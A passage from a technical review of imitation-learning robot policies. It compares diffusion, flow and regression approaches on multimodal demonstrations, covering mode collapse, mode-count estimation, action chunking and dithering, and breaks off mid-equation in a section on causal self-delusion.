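Diffusion and flow policies, which have no encoder whose information a penalty could restrict, are limited by how sharply the action can change with the starting noise. If a sampler adds no fresh noise after the start, it is a fixed function from the starting noise to an action. Its *Lipschitz constant* L is the most the action can change per unit of change in the noise.

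At the T-junction, the flow has to switch from left to right at a noise value of about 0.25. Suppose only steering within 0.1 of a full turn avoids the wall. The output then has to cross a gap of 1.8, which takes a strip of noise values at least 1.8/L wide. With L = 10, the strip is 0.18 wide and contains about 7% of noise draws, so about 7% of cars hit the wall. With L = 100, about 0.7% of cars do.

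Datres and colleagues prove a general version for Gaussian noise with any number of dimensions. Suppose the modes are at least a distance Δ apart, and N of them each have a probability above τ. If B is the probability of an action outside every mode, then

L × B ≥ (N - 1) × (Δ/2) × φ(Φ⁻¹(τ))

where φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ⁻¹(τ) is the point that a share τ of draws falls below. A policy that covers many distant modes must therefore change very abruptly somewhere or produce invalid actions. They also prove a limit on N that depends only on L/Δ, but it is very loose. For τ = 0.01, it rules out sixteen modes only when L/Δ is below about 0.03.

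The bound on invalid actions is more useful. To cover sixteen modes with τ = 0.01 and at most 1% invalid actions, L/Δ must be at least 20. On the tasks with sixteen routes, the diffusion and flow policies had values between 1.7 and 3.5. When Datres and colleagues moved gradually between two noise draws that led to different routes, about half of the intermediate paths were invalid. On the two easier tasks, L/Δ was between 7.7 and 21, well above what the bound requires for them, and almost none of the intermediate paths were invalid.

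The measurements fit the theory but don't prove that smoothness caused the failures. They come from a sample of noise draws and can underestimate L. The policy with a learned codebook can also jump between codes without passing through anything in between, yet it succeeded only 52% of the time on the hard tasks, so steering precisely past so many obstacles may be difficult in itself. Still, many common techniques for stabilising training make a network smoother, so an engineer who needs several modes should check how those techniques affect the modes.

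### Balanced data and a one-sided policy

A diffusion policy can lose a mode even when the data are perfectly balanced. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. They started the block half a turn from its target, so turning it clockwise or counterclockwise worked equally well. They also put each demonstration in the same training batch as its mirror image.

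All ten trained policies nevertheless went mostly in one direction. Eight went only in that direction in all 50 of their trials, and on average the more frequent direction accounted for 97.6% of trials. That direction was clockwise for some policies and counterclockwise for others, so the task itself did not favour either.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues calculated the best possible denoiser directly from the demonstrated actions, much as in the T-junction table. This denoiser used both directions about equally often. From 256 noise draws, it produced actions resembling 174 different demonstrations, while the trained networks produced actions resembling 2.6 on average. So the diffusion method can preserve both directions, but the networks did not learn to.

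They traced the failure to the noise level at which the two directions begin to separate. Moving the noisy action from one side to the other changed the ideal denoiser's guess by 4.29, but the trained network's guess by only 0.24. At the T-junction, this would be like guessing close to -0.2 both times in the middle row of the table, where the right guesses are -0.72 and +0.47. A small bias towards one side can then push nearly every sample in the same direction.

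Zhang and colleagues blame the random pairing of actions and noise, which gives the network similar noisy inputs with conflicting targets. They change only the pairing. For each batch, the Hungarian matching algorithm pairs noise draws with actions so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. If a batch has six left turns and four right turns, the six lowest noise values would mostly go to the left turns. The network can then use the noise as a clue to the direction.

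The share of the less common direction in Push-T rose from 2.4% to 35%, with no loss in performance. On two tasks with four modes each, the ordinary policy never used one mode, and the new pairing restored it. But success fell from 100% to 93% on one task and from 87% to 73% on the other, where the restored mode worked only 40% of the time. On a real humanoid robot that could use either arm, the new policy used both equally, but success fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100% to 90% on another.

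The pairing may also be risky because a batch usually mixes many observations. If the batch contains a lot of straight driving, the pairing will mostly match middling noise values with straight roads and extreme values with turns. At a T-junction in deployment, the policy can then draw a middling value that it rarely saw there in training. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the drop in success on the four-mode tasks to the restored modes, which the policy was still learning.

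Applying the new pairing from the start lowered the Push-T score from 95% to 90%, and applying it late left the policy more one-sided. Zhang and colleagues switch it on when the policy scores at least 60% and every mode still appears in its trials. Training needs no mode labels, but someone has to recognise the modes to check that they all still appear.

### Recording several actions for one observation

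Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, look for the cause of collapse in the data. In most datasets, each exact image occurs once, with one action. Recordings from a hundred slightly different T-junctions could therefore mean that drivers go both ways at every junction, or that the correct turn depends on small details such as the position of a tree. A large network that trains for long enough can memorise one action for each image, as if the second explanation were true.

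They tested this with an artificial demonstrator that chose among four equally likely modes. They trained three policies, each on 1,000 observation-action pairs. The first dataset had 1,000 observations with one action each, the second had 100 with ten each, and the third had 10 with a hundred each. All three policies largely memorised their data. With one action per observation, the policy used a single mode at each training observation, and drawing a hundred samples instead of ten revealed hardly any other modes. With a hundred actions per observation, the policy used all four modes about equally.

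A simple inequality explains the result. If d measures the distance between two distributions of actions, then

|d(policy, demonstrator) - d(recorded, demonstrator)| ≤ d(policy, recorded)

When a policy memorises its data, the right-hand side is close to zero, so the policy is about as far from the demonstrator as the recorded actions are. Only a more representative recording can then bring it closer. At a 60–40 junction, a single recorded action can include only one of the turns, but ten would include both more than 99% of the time.

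With 100,000 pairs, the policy trained on one action per observation did as well as the others, because it had learned to generalise from neighbouring observations. Recording several actions per observation therefore helps when data are sparse, and Chew Chia and colleagues argue that typical robot datasets are sparse.

This may not explain the collapse in Push-T. Zhang and colleagues' ideal denoiser had well over a hundred demonstrated actions available for a single observation, so the data probably contained the alternative actions. But in the navigation tests, where the layout of each task was also fixed, the diffusion policy found both routes around the obstacles. Nobody has yet tested the two explanations against each other in one experiment.

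Chew Chia and colleagues also tried the idea on a simulated robot that unloads four boxes from a truck. At a random tenth of the time steps, they had the demonstrator, a planning program, generate ten separate plans from the same state, a method they call *vine sampling* after an older technique in reinforcement learning. In one example, ten samples from the resulting policy reached for three of the four possible grasps, while ten samples from an ordinary policy all reached for the same one. The variety was useful because the robot could simulate several candidates and carry out the best. Adding random noise to an ordinary policy also made its actions more varied, but it worked less well because the noise didn't produce the alternatives the demonstrator would have chosen.

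Collecting data with the extra plans took about 30 times as much computing time. Vine sampling also requires a way to return to exactly the same state, unless the demonstrator can plan without moving anything. Returning to the same state is easy in a simulator but hard with a real robot and a human operator.

It also relies on the demonstrator making a new choice each time. The planning program shuffled its list of grasps before every plan, but a driver going home will turn left at the T-junction all ten times. To record both turns, the engineer would have to give the driver different destinations, and could then simply record each destination as a command.

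## Checking whether a dataset calls for such a policy

Generative policies are slower than regression policies. In speed tests by Datres and colleagues, a regression policy produced about 34 action chunks a second on average, and a flow policy about six. Engineers usually accept the slower speed because they expect the data to contain conflicting actions, but they can check for conflicts before training.

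### Counting the modes

At the T-junction the check is easy, because a hundred drivers saw the same image and their steering falls into two clusters. Real recordings almost never repeat an observation exactly, so the engineer has to group similar ones. Actions within a group then differ partly because the observations differ. On a bend, a car near the left edge of its lane needs slightly different steering from one near the right edge, even if the drivers agree completely on how to take the bend.

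Datres and colleagues correct for this. For one recorded state, they find nearby states in other demonstrations of the same task, taking at most one from each demonstration. They compress the actions that follow each state into two numbers and fit a mixture of bell curves to the states and actions together. They use the mixture to calculate the distribution of actions at exactly the original state. They draw 4,096 samples from this distribution, move each one uphill to the nearest peak, and count the peaks that attract at least 2.5% of the samples. Counting peaks instead of curves avoids the weakness of Choi and colleagues' network.

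On the four navigation tasks, which have 2, 4, 16 and 16 routes, this method gave 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. Datres and colleagues then applied it to six robot datasets, sampling 1,000 states from each. Five are standard simulation benchmarks, and the sixth contains their own demonstrations of a surgical robot grasping tissue.

| Dataset | Modes in the next 10 actions | Modes in the next 30 actions |
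|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.068 | 1.005 |
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.136 | 1.164 |
| Kitchen | 1.143 | 1.231 |
| LIBERO | 1.014 | 1.027 |
| Meta-World | 1.037 | 1.067 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.468 | 2.267 |

The simulation benchmarks contain surprisingly little conflict, given that researchers have used several of them to test policies designed to represent many modes. In Kitchen, for example, people completed four household tasks in any order they liked.

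These averages can hide a serious conflict. If a drive has a hundred recorded moments and drivers split between two actions at only one of them, the average is 1.01 modes, but the action taken at that moment may determine whether the car hits a wall. Datres and colleagues note that ambiguity may be concentrated at the start of a task or where paths branch, so an engineer should also look at individual states. *ElevateHead* (2026) uses a similar estimator and treats any state with at least two modes as a decision point.

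*MOSS* (2026) gives each state a score instead. It groups moments with similar past observations and actions, then compares the variance between the clusters of future actions, V_B, with the variance inside them, V_W:

r = V_B / (V_B + βV_W + δ)

The constant β sets the weight of the variance within clusters, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With β = 1, the score at the T-junction is 0.96/0.97, or 0.99, which is the share of the variance due to intention under the law of total variance. On a bend where drivers differ only because of unsteady hands, the score is close to zero. In the *MOSS* experiments, the predicted score peaked where behaviours diverged and fell once the choice was clear.

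### Choosing the horizon and the radius

The number of modes depends on how far ahead the engineer looks. Two drivers approaching the T-junction may brake in the same way for a second before one turns left and the other right, so two modes appear only if the window extends past the braking. This probably explains why the tissue-grasping estimate rose from 1.47 to 2.27 with a longer window, close to the two grasps that people used. In Push-T, however, a longer window lowered the estimate slightly. The most useful window is as long as the action chunk that the policy will predict.

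The radius determines which states count as nearby. Datres and colleagues express each coordinate of the state in standard deviations and use the root-mean-square difference between two states as the distance. The table uses a radius of 0.5. For Kitchen, with 30 actions, the estimate was 1.000 at a radius of 0.3, 1.231 at 0.5 and 1.145 at 1.0. The smallest radius probably left too few neighbours to reveal a second mode, so an estimate of one can mean either that the data are consistent or that there was almost nothing to compare. A large radius mixes different situations, which can merge two clusters or create an apparent conflict. The tissue-grasping estimate was 2.267 at all three radii, which makes it more convincing.

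The estimate also depends on which moments count as "nearby." Datres and colleagues compare the robot's position, not its camera images, so two moments count as similar if the arm is in the same pose, even when the object is somewhere else. This could make the estimate too high or too low. They leave estimates based on images to future work, although many policies act on images.

### The tissue-grasping robot

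In the tissue-grasping task, the demonstrations really did conflict. People had demonstrated two ways to grasp the tissue, and the path halfway between them led to a delicate region that the robot had to avoid. Each policy had 20 trials.

The regression policy failed in all 20 trials because it averaged the two grasps and took hold of the delicate region. A flow policy succeeded 19 times and used both grasps equally often. One variant of the CVAE used only one grasp but still succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. Another variant used both grasps almost equally but succeeded only 13 times.

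With so few trials, the difference between 17 and 19 successes could easily be chance, but regression's failure could not. The robot only needed to carry out one grasp without drifting towards the other, so a collapsed policy can succeed if either grasp is acceptable.

Regression was competitive on the simulation benchmarks, where the estimated number of modes was close to one. In UR3 BlockPush, it placed an average of 1.99 of the two blocks, against 1.61 for the flow policy at its best. In LIBERO, it succeeded in 93.6% of trials and the flow policy in 92.3%. An ordinary CVAE did better than both, with 97.1%, even though the estimated number of modes was only about 1.03. Generative policies can evidently have advantages besides representing conflicting actions.

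### Twenty-eight benchmarks with matched networks

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) investigated where those advantages come from. They suspected that earlier studies had given generative policies better networks than the regression policies used for comparison, so they built both kinds of policy from the same networks. To turn a flow network into a regression policy, they set its noise and time inputs to zero and trained it to predict the action directly.

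They compared the two on 28 benchmarks, whose inputs included exact object positions, camera images, 3D point clouds and written instructions. For most single-task benchmarks, they used three modern architectures with about 20 million parameters each. For LIBERO, they fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot model.

Regression nearly matched flow on most benchmarks, including Push-T and most of the image-based tasks. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful, which required high precision. The clearest case was Tool-Hang, where a robot arm must insert a part very accurately. Flow succeeded in 68% to 86% of trials on that task, depending on the architecture, and regression in 40% to 68%.

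These results depend on giving each method its best architecture. Square is another manipulation task, with demonstrations from people of mixed skill. On it, one transformer succeeded in 88% of trials with flow and 72% with regression, while a U-Net succeeded in 90% with flow and 94% with regression. An engineer who tests only the transformer could mistakenly conclude that the task needs a generative policy.

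### Three tests of the usual explanation

Pan and colleagues then tested whether flow's remaining advantage came from representing several modes. They drew many actions from a trained flow policy at moments that should be ambiguous. In Push-T, the robot could go around either side of the block. At the start of Kitchen, several tasks could come first. Before insertion in Tool-Hang, people had paused for different lengths of time. The samples formed a single cluster at each moment, and in Push-T they all went to the same side.

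The second test replaced the random samples with their average, which made little difference here. At the T-junction, by contrast, averaging a good policy's samples would send the car into the wall.

| Action taken | Push-T | Kitchen | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean of 64 samples | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Sample with starting noise set to zero | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

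Both tests examine the trained policy, so they can't show that the demonstrations were free of conflict. Zhang and colleagues' diffusion policies also went mostly one way in Push-T, even though the training data were perfectly balanced. A flow policy may have lost a mode that was in the recordings, but if it succeeds with only one mode, its success can't depend on having several.

For the third test, Pan and colleagues removed the conflict from the data. They took a trained flow policy for Tool-Hang, set its starting noise to zero so that it always gave the same action for the same observation, and recorded its successful runs as new demonstrations. When trained on the original human data, flow succeeded in 78% of trials and regression in 58%. When trained on the new data, flow succeeded in 72% and regression in 64%.

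Flow therefore still has an advantage when every observation has exactly one action, but the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 8. That looks like more than the slight narrowing Pan and colleagues describe. They allow for some hidden conflict in the human data, and conflicting actions or ordinary human noise could account for more than half of the original gap. The new data may also have been easier to learn for other reasons, since a neural network produced them.

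A further experiment by Pan and colleagues supports their view that inconsistent data is not the main reason regression falls behind. To make the Tool-Hang data worse, they collected new demonstrations using a policy with added noise and occasional delays. If inconsistent data were the main problem, regression should have fallen further behind flow. On the U-Net, regression's best result was 70% and flow's was 76%, compared with 76% and 84% on the human data. On the other two architectures, the gap was also no larger than on the human data. However, the delays create conflict about when to act, not about which of two routes to take.

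### Regression in two steps

If representing several modes isn't the reason, something else about flow policies must help. Pan and colleagues separate three ingredients: learning a distribution, adding noise during training, and computing the action in several steps that each have their own training target. To test the last two without the first, they designed the *minimal iterative policy*, which is regression carried out twice. Training minimises

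‖π(o, 0, 0) - a‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) - a‖²

The first term is ordinary regression from the observation o to the recorded action a. In the second, the network also receives a copy of the action slightly corrupted by random noise z, and learns to recover the original. The last input indicates which step the network is performing.

When the policy acts, it first computes a rough action â₀ = π(o, 0, 0). It then scales this down and feeds it back in:

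â = π(o, 0.9â₀, 0.9)

No noise enters at this stage, so the policy always gives the same action for the same observation.

At the T-junction, the first step returns the mean, -0.2, so the second step receives -0.18. During training, the second step's inputs were scattered closely around -0.9 for left turns and +0.9 for right turns. Even an ideal second step would return -1, because -0.18 is more likely to have come from a left turn, so the car would never turn right. A real network might return anything, because the second step almost never received values near -0.18 in training.

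On Tool-Hang, the two-step policy succeeded in 80% of trials on average over the three architectures. Flow did about as well, but it used nine network evaluations per action chunk, while the two-step policy used two. Success was 54% for a one-step policy with added noise and also 54% for two steps without noise. It fell to 42% when the first step had no training target of its own, so the combination matters.

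The results on LIBERO were similar. The table gives success rates in percent for four groups of tasks, with the longest tasks in the last group.

| Tasks | Regression, squared error | Regression, absolute error | Two-step policy | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 92.6 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 97.4 |
| Goal | 94.6 | 88.0 | 95.2 | 95.0 |
| Spatial | 97.2 | 95.8 | 97.6 | 95.8 |
| Long | 78.0 | 62.4 | 82.2 | 81.6 |

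Regression with squared error comes within five points of flow in every group. Absolute error does much worse on the long tasks, although it worked well in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, which used a different base model.

Pan and colleagues think the two steps help when the robot drifts into a situation the demonstrations don't cover. They disturbed the robot slightly and compared each policy's next action with combinations of the actions people had taken in the most similar states. Flow and the two-step policy stayed closer to those combinations than ordinary regression did. In a precise insertion, an error in one direction may matter far more than an equal error in another, so staying close to what people do could be enough to succeed. Pan and colleagues can't yet explain why the two steps have this effect.

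### Why conflicts seldom appear

People make different choices in Kitchen, but regression does not average them. Pan and colleagues point to the number of dimensions in an observation as the reason. If the range of each of d coordinates is split in half, a dataset needs 2^d examples to have one in every combination of halves. The version of Kitchen in *ElevateHead* has 30 robot and object coordinates, so it would need more than a billion examples, and the original dataset has 566 demonstrations. This calculation exaggerates the shortage because real observations occupy only a small part of the space, but two people still rarely make opposite choices in almost exactly the same state.

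A network can then fit both choices without averaging them. Suppose one driver at a T-junction turns left in sunshine and another turns right in cloudy weather. The network can learn to turn left in bright light and right in dull light, switching sharply between the two as the light changes. The light has nothing to do with where the drivers were going, but the car makes a proper turn either way.

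Pan and colleagues measured this sharpness by disturbing the robot slightly and checking how much its next action changed. For the regression policy, the average change per unit of disturbance was 0.90 in Push-T, 1.71 in Tool-Hang and 14.07 in Kitchen. For the flow policy, it was 0.45, 1.41 and 12.43. Both policies were far more sensitive in Kitchen, where people had done the tasks in different orders, as would be expected if the policies were switching between those choices.

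One might expect flow to switch more sharply because it runs its network several times. Pan and colleagues prove a limit for the case in which the actions at each observation form a single peak. If the flow's predicted velocity changes by at most L per unit change in the observation, then the final action changes by at most

L√(1 + 1/κ)

where κ measures how narrow the peak is. For a bell curve with variance 0.01, like the jitter at the T-junction, κ is 100 and the limit is only 0.5% above L. Extra steps therefore add almost nothing to the policy's ability to switch. The limit doesn't apply when there are several peaks.

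Sharp switching can also make a regression policy look as if it had kept several modes. Over 1,000 runs in Kitchen, regression completed the tasks in about as many different orders as flow did. Each run started slightly differently, and those small differences could change the order. To find out whether a policy has several options in the same state, an engineer has to restart it from that state many times. Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024) base a measure on this test in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*. A policy scores 1 if it uses every known behaviour equally often from a given start, and 0 if it always does the same thing, as a regression policy does.

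They also recorded human demonstrations that deliberately contained several behaviours in equal numbers, which makes their data a harder test of Pan and colleagues' conclusion. They compared regression with diffusion on the same type of transformer, using exact object positions. When the robot pushed two blocks into two zones, regression succeeded in 86% of trials and diffusion in 85%. When it had to align a box, which people had pushed from either the inside or the outside, the rates were 83% and 84%. But when it had to place the first block of a stack, regression succeeded in only 24% of trials and diffusion in 90%. Stacking also requires precision, so this gap could come from either that or the mix of behaviours.

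Another task had 24 possible routes around obstacles and one fixed starting position. Regression succeeded in 83% of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 0.41 over six training runs. Five runs that always succeed and one that always fails would produce these figures. If that is what happened, an engineer who trained only one policy could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The sparse-data explanation also suggests that regression will fail when very similar observations are followed by clearly different actions, because the network has little basis for choosing between them. The surgical robot and navigation tasks had such data. A dataset may develop this problem as it grows. The policies of Chew Chia and colleagues stopped memorising single choices once they had 100,000 examples. A regression policy that did the same would start to average, so one that works with 200 demonstrations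 may fail with 200,000.

Pan and colleagues used common benchmarks and leave open how much conflict appears when one policy learns many tasks. LIBERO tests this only partially, because the policy receives an instruction that names the task. Pan and colleagues also leave large-scale pretraining for future work. Datres and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether large real-robot datasets contain as little conflict as the simulated ones.

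### Adding randomness only where people disagree

Some researchers have responded by looking for a compromise between regression and generative policies. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, argue that a robot needs randomness only at moments when people made different choices. Their flow policy starts from a blend of recent actions and noise:

a₀ = (1 - w) × recent actions + w × noise

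A small network sets w separately for each number in the action. When w is near 0, the policy starts close to the action it must output and behaves much like regression, while a w near 1 makes it behave like an ordinary flow policy. The policy also saves time by using fewer steps when w is small.

Starting from recent actions makes the prediction easier, so training has to keep w from always falling to zero. For each recorded moment, the method finds others with similar past actions and measures how much the next actions differ. It adds a penalty if the blended starting points vary less than those next actions do.

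Jia, An and colleagues tested the method on four real-robot tasks, each with two valid choices. In one task, people had picked up a mug 100 times by the rim and 100 times by the handle. Compared with ordinary flow, the method raised average success by 16.67% and cut the time to compute an action from about 28 milliseconds to 5. It also used the two choices at least as evenly as flow in most tasks. The speedup is better established than the gain in success, because at least two of the tasks had only ten trials per policy.

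The measure of disagreement is the average difference between people's next actions, so it can't distinguish two separate choices from one choice carried out carelessly. Drivers with very unsteady hands could produce the same value as the T-junction, and the policy would then add randomness where it should remove it. The *MOSS* score handles this better because it falls when actions vary within a cluster. The search for similar moments uses only past actions, so it can match a straight road with a junction if the cars arrived in the same way.

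Another compromise is to train a diffusion policy with some regression as well. In *Diffusion-2BC*, two sets of layers share the part of the network that processes the image. One learns to remove noise from actions, and the other learns to predict the action directly. The combined loss is

α × regression loss + (1 - α) × diffusion loss

with α = 0.3 in some of the experiments. After training, the engineer discards the regression layers. They never choose an action, but they help the shared layers learn which parts of the image matter for driving.

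In the simulated claw machine, the average distance between the chosen point and the nearest toy was 4.02 for regression, 0.68 for diffusion and 0.61 for the combined policy. In the CARLA driving experiments, when the image showed the planned route, the combined policy first completed all its test drives after 150 rounds of training, and diffusion alone did so after 300.

The difference was larger when the image didn't show the route and the car could choose its own way. At the best point in training, the car drove an average of 125 units with regression, 52 with diffusion and 305 with the combination. With diffusion alone, it could turn either way but often failed soon afterwards. These averages come from only two training runs per method and five drives per evaluation, and picking the best of many evaluations favours a policy whose results vary a lot. The evidence that the car still took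 different routes consists of selected examples.

The regression loss can do harm if it acts on the generative policy's own output. Jia, An and colleagues tried this on a navigation task with four passages. In 100 runs, ordinary flow used the passages 20, 24, 29 and 24 times. With the extra loss, it used them 10, 36, 40 and 4 times, as the policy moved towards the middle. Their method avoids this by reducing the regression loss wherever w is large, and *Diffusion-2BC* does so by using separate layers.

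### Deciding which policy to train

*Validation loss*, the error on demonstrations kept out of training, is a poor guide here, although engineers often use it to choose between policies. In Pan and colleagues' tests on Tool-Hang, one transformer trained with regression had a validation loss of 0.063 and succeeded in 20% of trials. When trained with flow, it had a higher loss of 0.080 but succeeded in 76%. For the U-Net, using nine flow steps instead of one raised success from 36% to 58% while the loss stayed at 0.053.

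Validation loss does not measure the effects of covariate shift, and when people disagree, it can also be lower for a policy that takes the wrong action. At the T-junction, a policy that always steers -0.2 has a squared error of 0.96 and always hits the wall. A policy that turns left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time never hits the wall, but has a squared error of 1.92 because its choice often differs from the recorded driver's.

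Trials are therefore necessary at several points in training. In UR3 BlockPush, Datres and colleagues' flow policy placed an average of 1.61 blocks after 200 rounds of training and 0.47 after 1,000.

A reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. Estimate the number of modes over the length of the planned action chunk, using several radii. Look at the states with the highest counts as well as the average, and check that each state has enough neighbours for the count to mean anything.
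2. Watch the recordings at those states. If an operator or passenger will care which choice the machine makes, record the choice as a command.
3. For the choices that remain open, try the average action in a simulator. If it is valid, as with two safe driving speeds, the conflict is harmless.
4. Train regression and a generative policy on the same network, with the same chunk length and more than one training run each. Test both at the decision points, restarting several times from the same state.
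5. If the generative policy does better, replace its samples with their mean and test again at those points. If the mean fails, the policy was relying on separate modes. If the mean works equally well, the advantage has another source, and a two-step regression policy may provide it at lower cost.
6. Repeat the estimate and the trials when the dataset grows or takes in new tasks, because conflicts that were too sparse to matter may start to affect the policy.

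## Holding to one choice from step to step

A generative policy can have the right distribution at every step and still fail to complete a turn. Suppose the image at the T-junction stays ambiguous for ten steps, and the policy draws a fresh action at each one. The probability that all ten draws agree is

0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. On average the car switches sides about four times, and its steering averages -0.2 over the ten steps, so it heads for the wall much as a regression policy would. This switching is called *dithering*. The car without codes in the InfoGAIL experiment did something similar when it began to pass on the right and then swerved left.

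The training loss scores each step separately, so it doesn't reveal the problem. A policy that takes only the current image as input can achieve a cross-entropy of 0.67 per step at best, or 6.7 over the ten steps. A policy that chose once and kept to that choice would have a total loss of 0.67, but it needs some way to carry the choice forward.

### Committing for a fixed time

Action chunks reduce the number of draws. If the car carries out five actions from each prediction, the ten steps need only two draws, which agree 52% of the time. With ten actions per prediction, one draw is enough. But chunks also make the car react later. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) points out that the later actions in a chunk are based on increasingly outdated observations. At ten actions a second and 50 km/h, a car carrying out a chunk of ten actions travels 14 metres before it can respond to anything new.

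*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on four simulated tasks. Its diffusion policies took the latest two frames as input and predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many of these the robot carried out before the next prediction. For policies trained on human demonstrations, success peaked at an intermediate number. When the robot made new predictions too often, it dithered. In Kitchen, it approached the light switch, then changed course towards a knob and collided. In Push-T, it jittered between two ways of pushing the block until time ran out.

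The team then replaced the human demonstrators with programs whose choices depended only on what the policy could also see. A new prediction after every action now worked best. On a furniture-assembly task, they added hidden behaviour to the program, including secret offsets to its path and pauses of varying length, and the intermediate peak returned. Since only the demonstrator had changed, this is strong evidence that hidden plans and timing make chunks useful. (In Kitchen, the policy trained on the program's demonstrations also received the order of the subtasks, which amounts to a command.)

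Pauses cause problems even when there is only one thing to do next. Suppose a person waits for nine steps and moves on the tenth. A policy that can't tell how long it has waited learns to move with probability 0.1 at each step, so about 35% of its pauses last longer than ten steps. A network that is biased slightly too far towards waiting may never move.

Lazzati and colleagues found that commitment often matters less than this suggests. They tested *delayed* policies, which draw a new action at every step, independently of the previous draw, but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. In Libero-90, a single-step policy succeeded in 68.9% of trials, a chunked policy in 89.2% and a delayed policy in 94.0%. On Tool Hang, a precise insertion task, the delayed policy succeeded in only 51.6% of trials, compared with 75.2% for the chunked policy. Choosing the delay at random at every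 step raised the delayed policy's success rate to 71.8%. Policies with random delays matched chunked policies on three real-robot tasks.

These results don't rule out dithering, because Lazzati and colleagues' policies showed little sign of having several modes, so their robots rarely had a second choice to switch to. A delayed policy can also handle a pause, since an image from before the pause predicts what the person does after it. At the T-junction, however, the older images may be ambiguous too, in which case actions drawn separately at each step would still conflict. Commitment also mattered at higher control rates of 50 to 60 actions a second. Delayed policies couldn't match chunks there, but performance improved a lot when the team treated every five actions as one. The team suggests that people adjust their movements only about two to ten times a second, so consecutive actions at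 these rates belong to the same human decision.

Some methods predict often but favour the plan already under way. *Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) samples several chunks and looks for one that continues the previous plan while still responding to changes. *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026) starts each new sample near the previous path. Zeng and colleagues object that any such link to old actions makes the robot less reactive. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) notes that the right balance between consistency and reactivity shifts between phases of a task, such as positioning, grasping and inserting.

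Averaging overlapping chunks is riskier, because averaging a left turn in one chunk with a right turn in the next produces a path straight ahead. On the Tool Hang task, averaging predictions made at different times succeeded 42.2% of the time, compared with 71.8% for picking one at random, though Lazzati and colleagues don't attribute the difference to conflicting actions.

### One draw for the whole task

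A policy can instead draw a latent variable z once, before the drive, and keep it until the end. If z stands for "left", every step produces part of a left turn, and the car can still use each new image to steer accurately. Over many drives, 60% go left and 40% go right.

This works only if z keeps its meaning from one step to the next. InfoGAIL encourages this by fixing one code for a whole drive during training. A CVAE trained on separate chunks has no such constraint, so the same z could produce a left turn from one image and a right turn from the next.

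Keeping the starting noise of a flow policy fixed has a similar weakness. At the T-junction, the trained flow turns left when the noise is below about 0.25. If the next image resembles places where only 55% of drivers turned left, that threshold drops to about 0.13, and 5% of noise draws switch from left to right. This is still far better than drawing new noise at each step, which would change the direction about half the time.

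If the choice is fixed, a car that has chosen left keeps trying to turn left even when that road is closed. A single left-or-right code also can't describe a route with several junctions. The policy needs either a richer code or a new draw after each junction, which requires it to detect when one choice has ended. IDIL, which learns a rule for how intentions change, is one way to do this.

### Inferring the choice from the past

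The policy can also receive its earlier observations and actions. In the recordings, a driver who began turning left kept turning left, so a policy that receives its first action as input learns to continue. Zeng and colleagues argue that a perfectly trained policy with at least as much history as the demonstrator can't switch back and forth between choices if the demonstrations never do, because such a path has zero probability.

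Their experiments support using history. On the furniture task with 200 human demonstrations, policies with two frames of history did best when they carried out six actions before each new prediction, while those with 16 or 20 frames did best with one or two. The team also tested two real-robot tasks: tipping exactly one pill out of a bottle, and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag. The table gives success rates over 20 trials, by the number of actions the robot carried out between predictions.

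| Frames of history | Pill, 2 actions | Pill, 8 actions | Paper, 2 actions | Paper, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Each figure is uncertain because there were so few trials, but the pattern is the same in both tasks. Short history works better with long commitments, and eight frames of history work better with short commitments.

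Performance at two actions fell again with 12 frames, probably because learning from longer histories takes more data. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, studied this problem with a robot that had to push a block to the centre of a table and later return it to the side it came from. Although the task requires memory, policies with a long history did worse than those with a short one when there were few demonstrations, but did better with more. The policies that managed the pushing usually also chose the correct side, so remembering was not the main difficulty. Network design also mattered, since one transformer failed badly with long histories where a U-Net worked. When data were scarce, training one policy on a range of history lengths raised success by a factor of 1.25 to 2, depending on the task.

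### Copying the last action

More training data don't always make it safe to give a policy the history of earlier steps as input. A hundred recorded steps at a red light may include 99 in which the driver stays still and one in which she pulls away. A policy that repeats its last action is right 99% of the time, but it never leaves the light. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) call this repetition *latching* in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* and list earlier reports of it in steering, braking and acceleration.

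At the red light, the policy could still learn the real reason for moving, because the camera shows the light change. If the reason is hidden, past actions give misleading information about it.

### Treating a random choice as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem using two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. In recordings of the expert, each box is chosen half the time, and the chosen box always contains the prize. A model trained on these recordings without being told where the prize is will pick a box at random. It will then predict with certainty that the box contains the prize, because the expert's choice always did, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*.

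The error comes from confusing two operations. *Conditioning* on an action means considering only the cases in which the expert took it. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, so it reveals the location. *Intervening* means setting the action without using the hidden fact, as the imitator does when it picks at random. Such a choice reveals nothing about the prize. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what happens next, the two updates are

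conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

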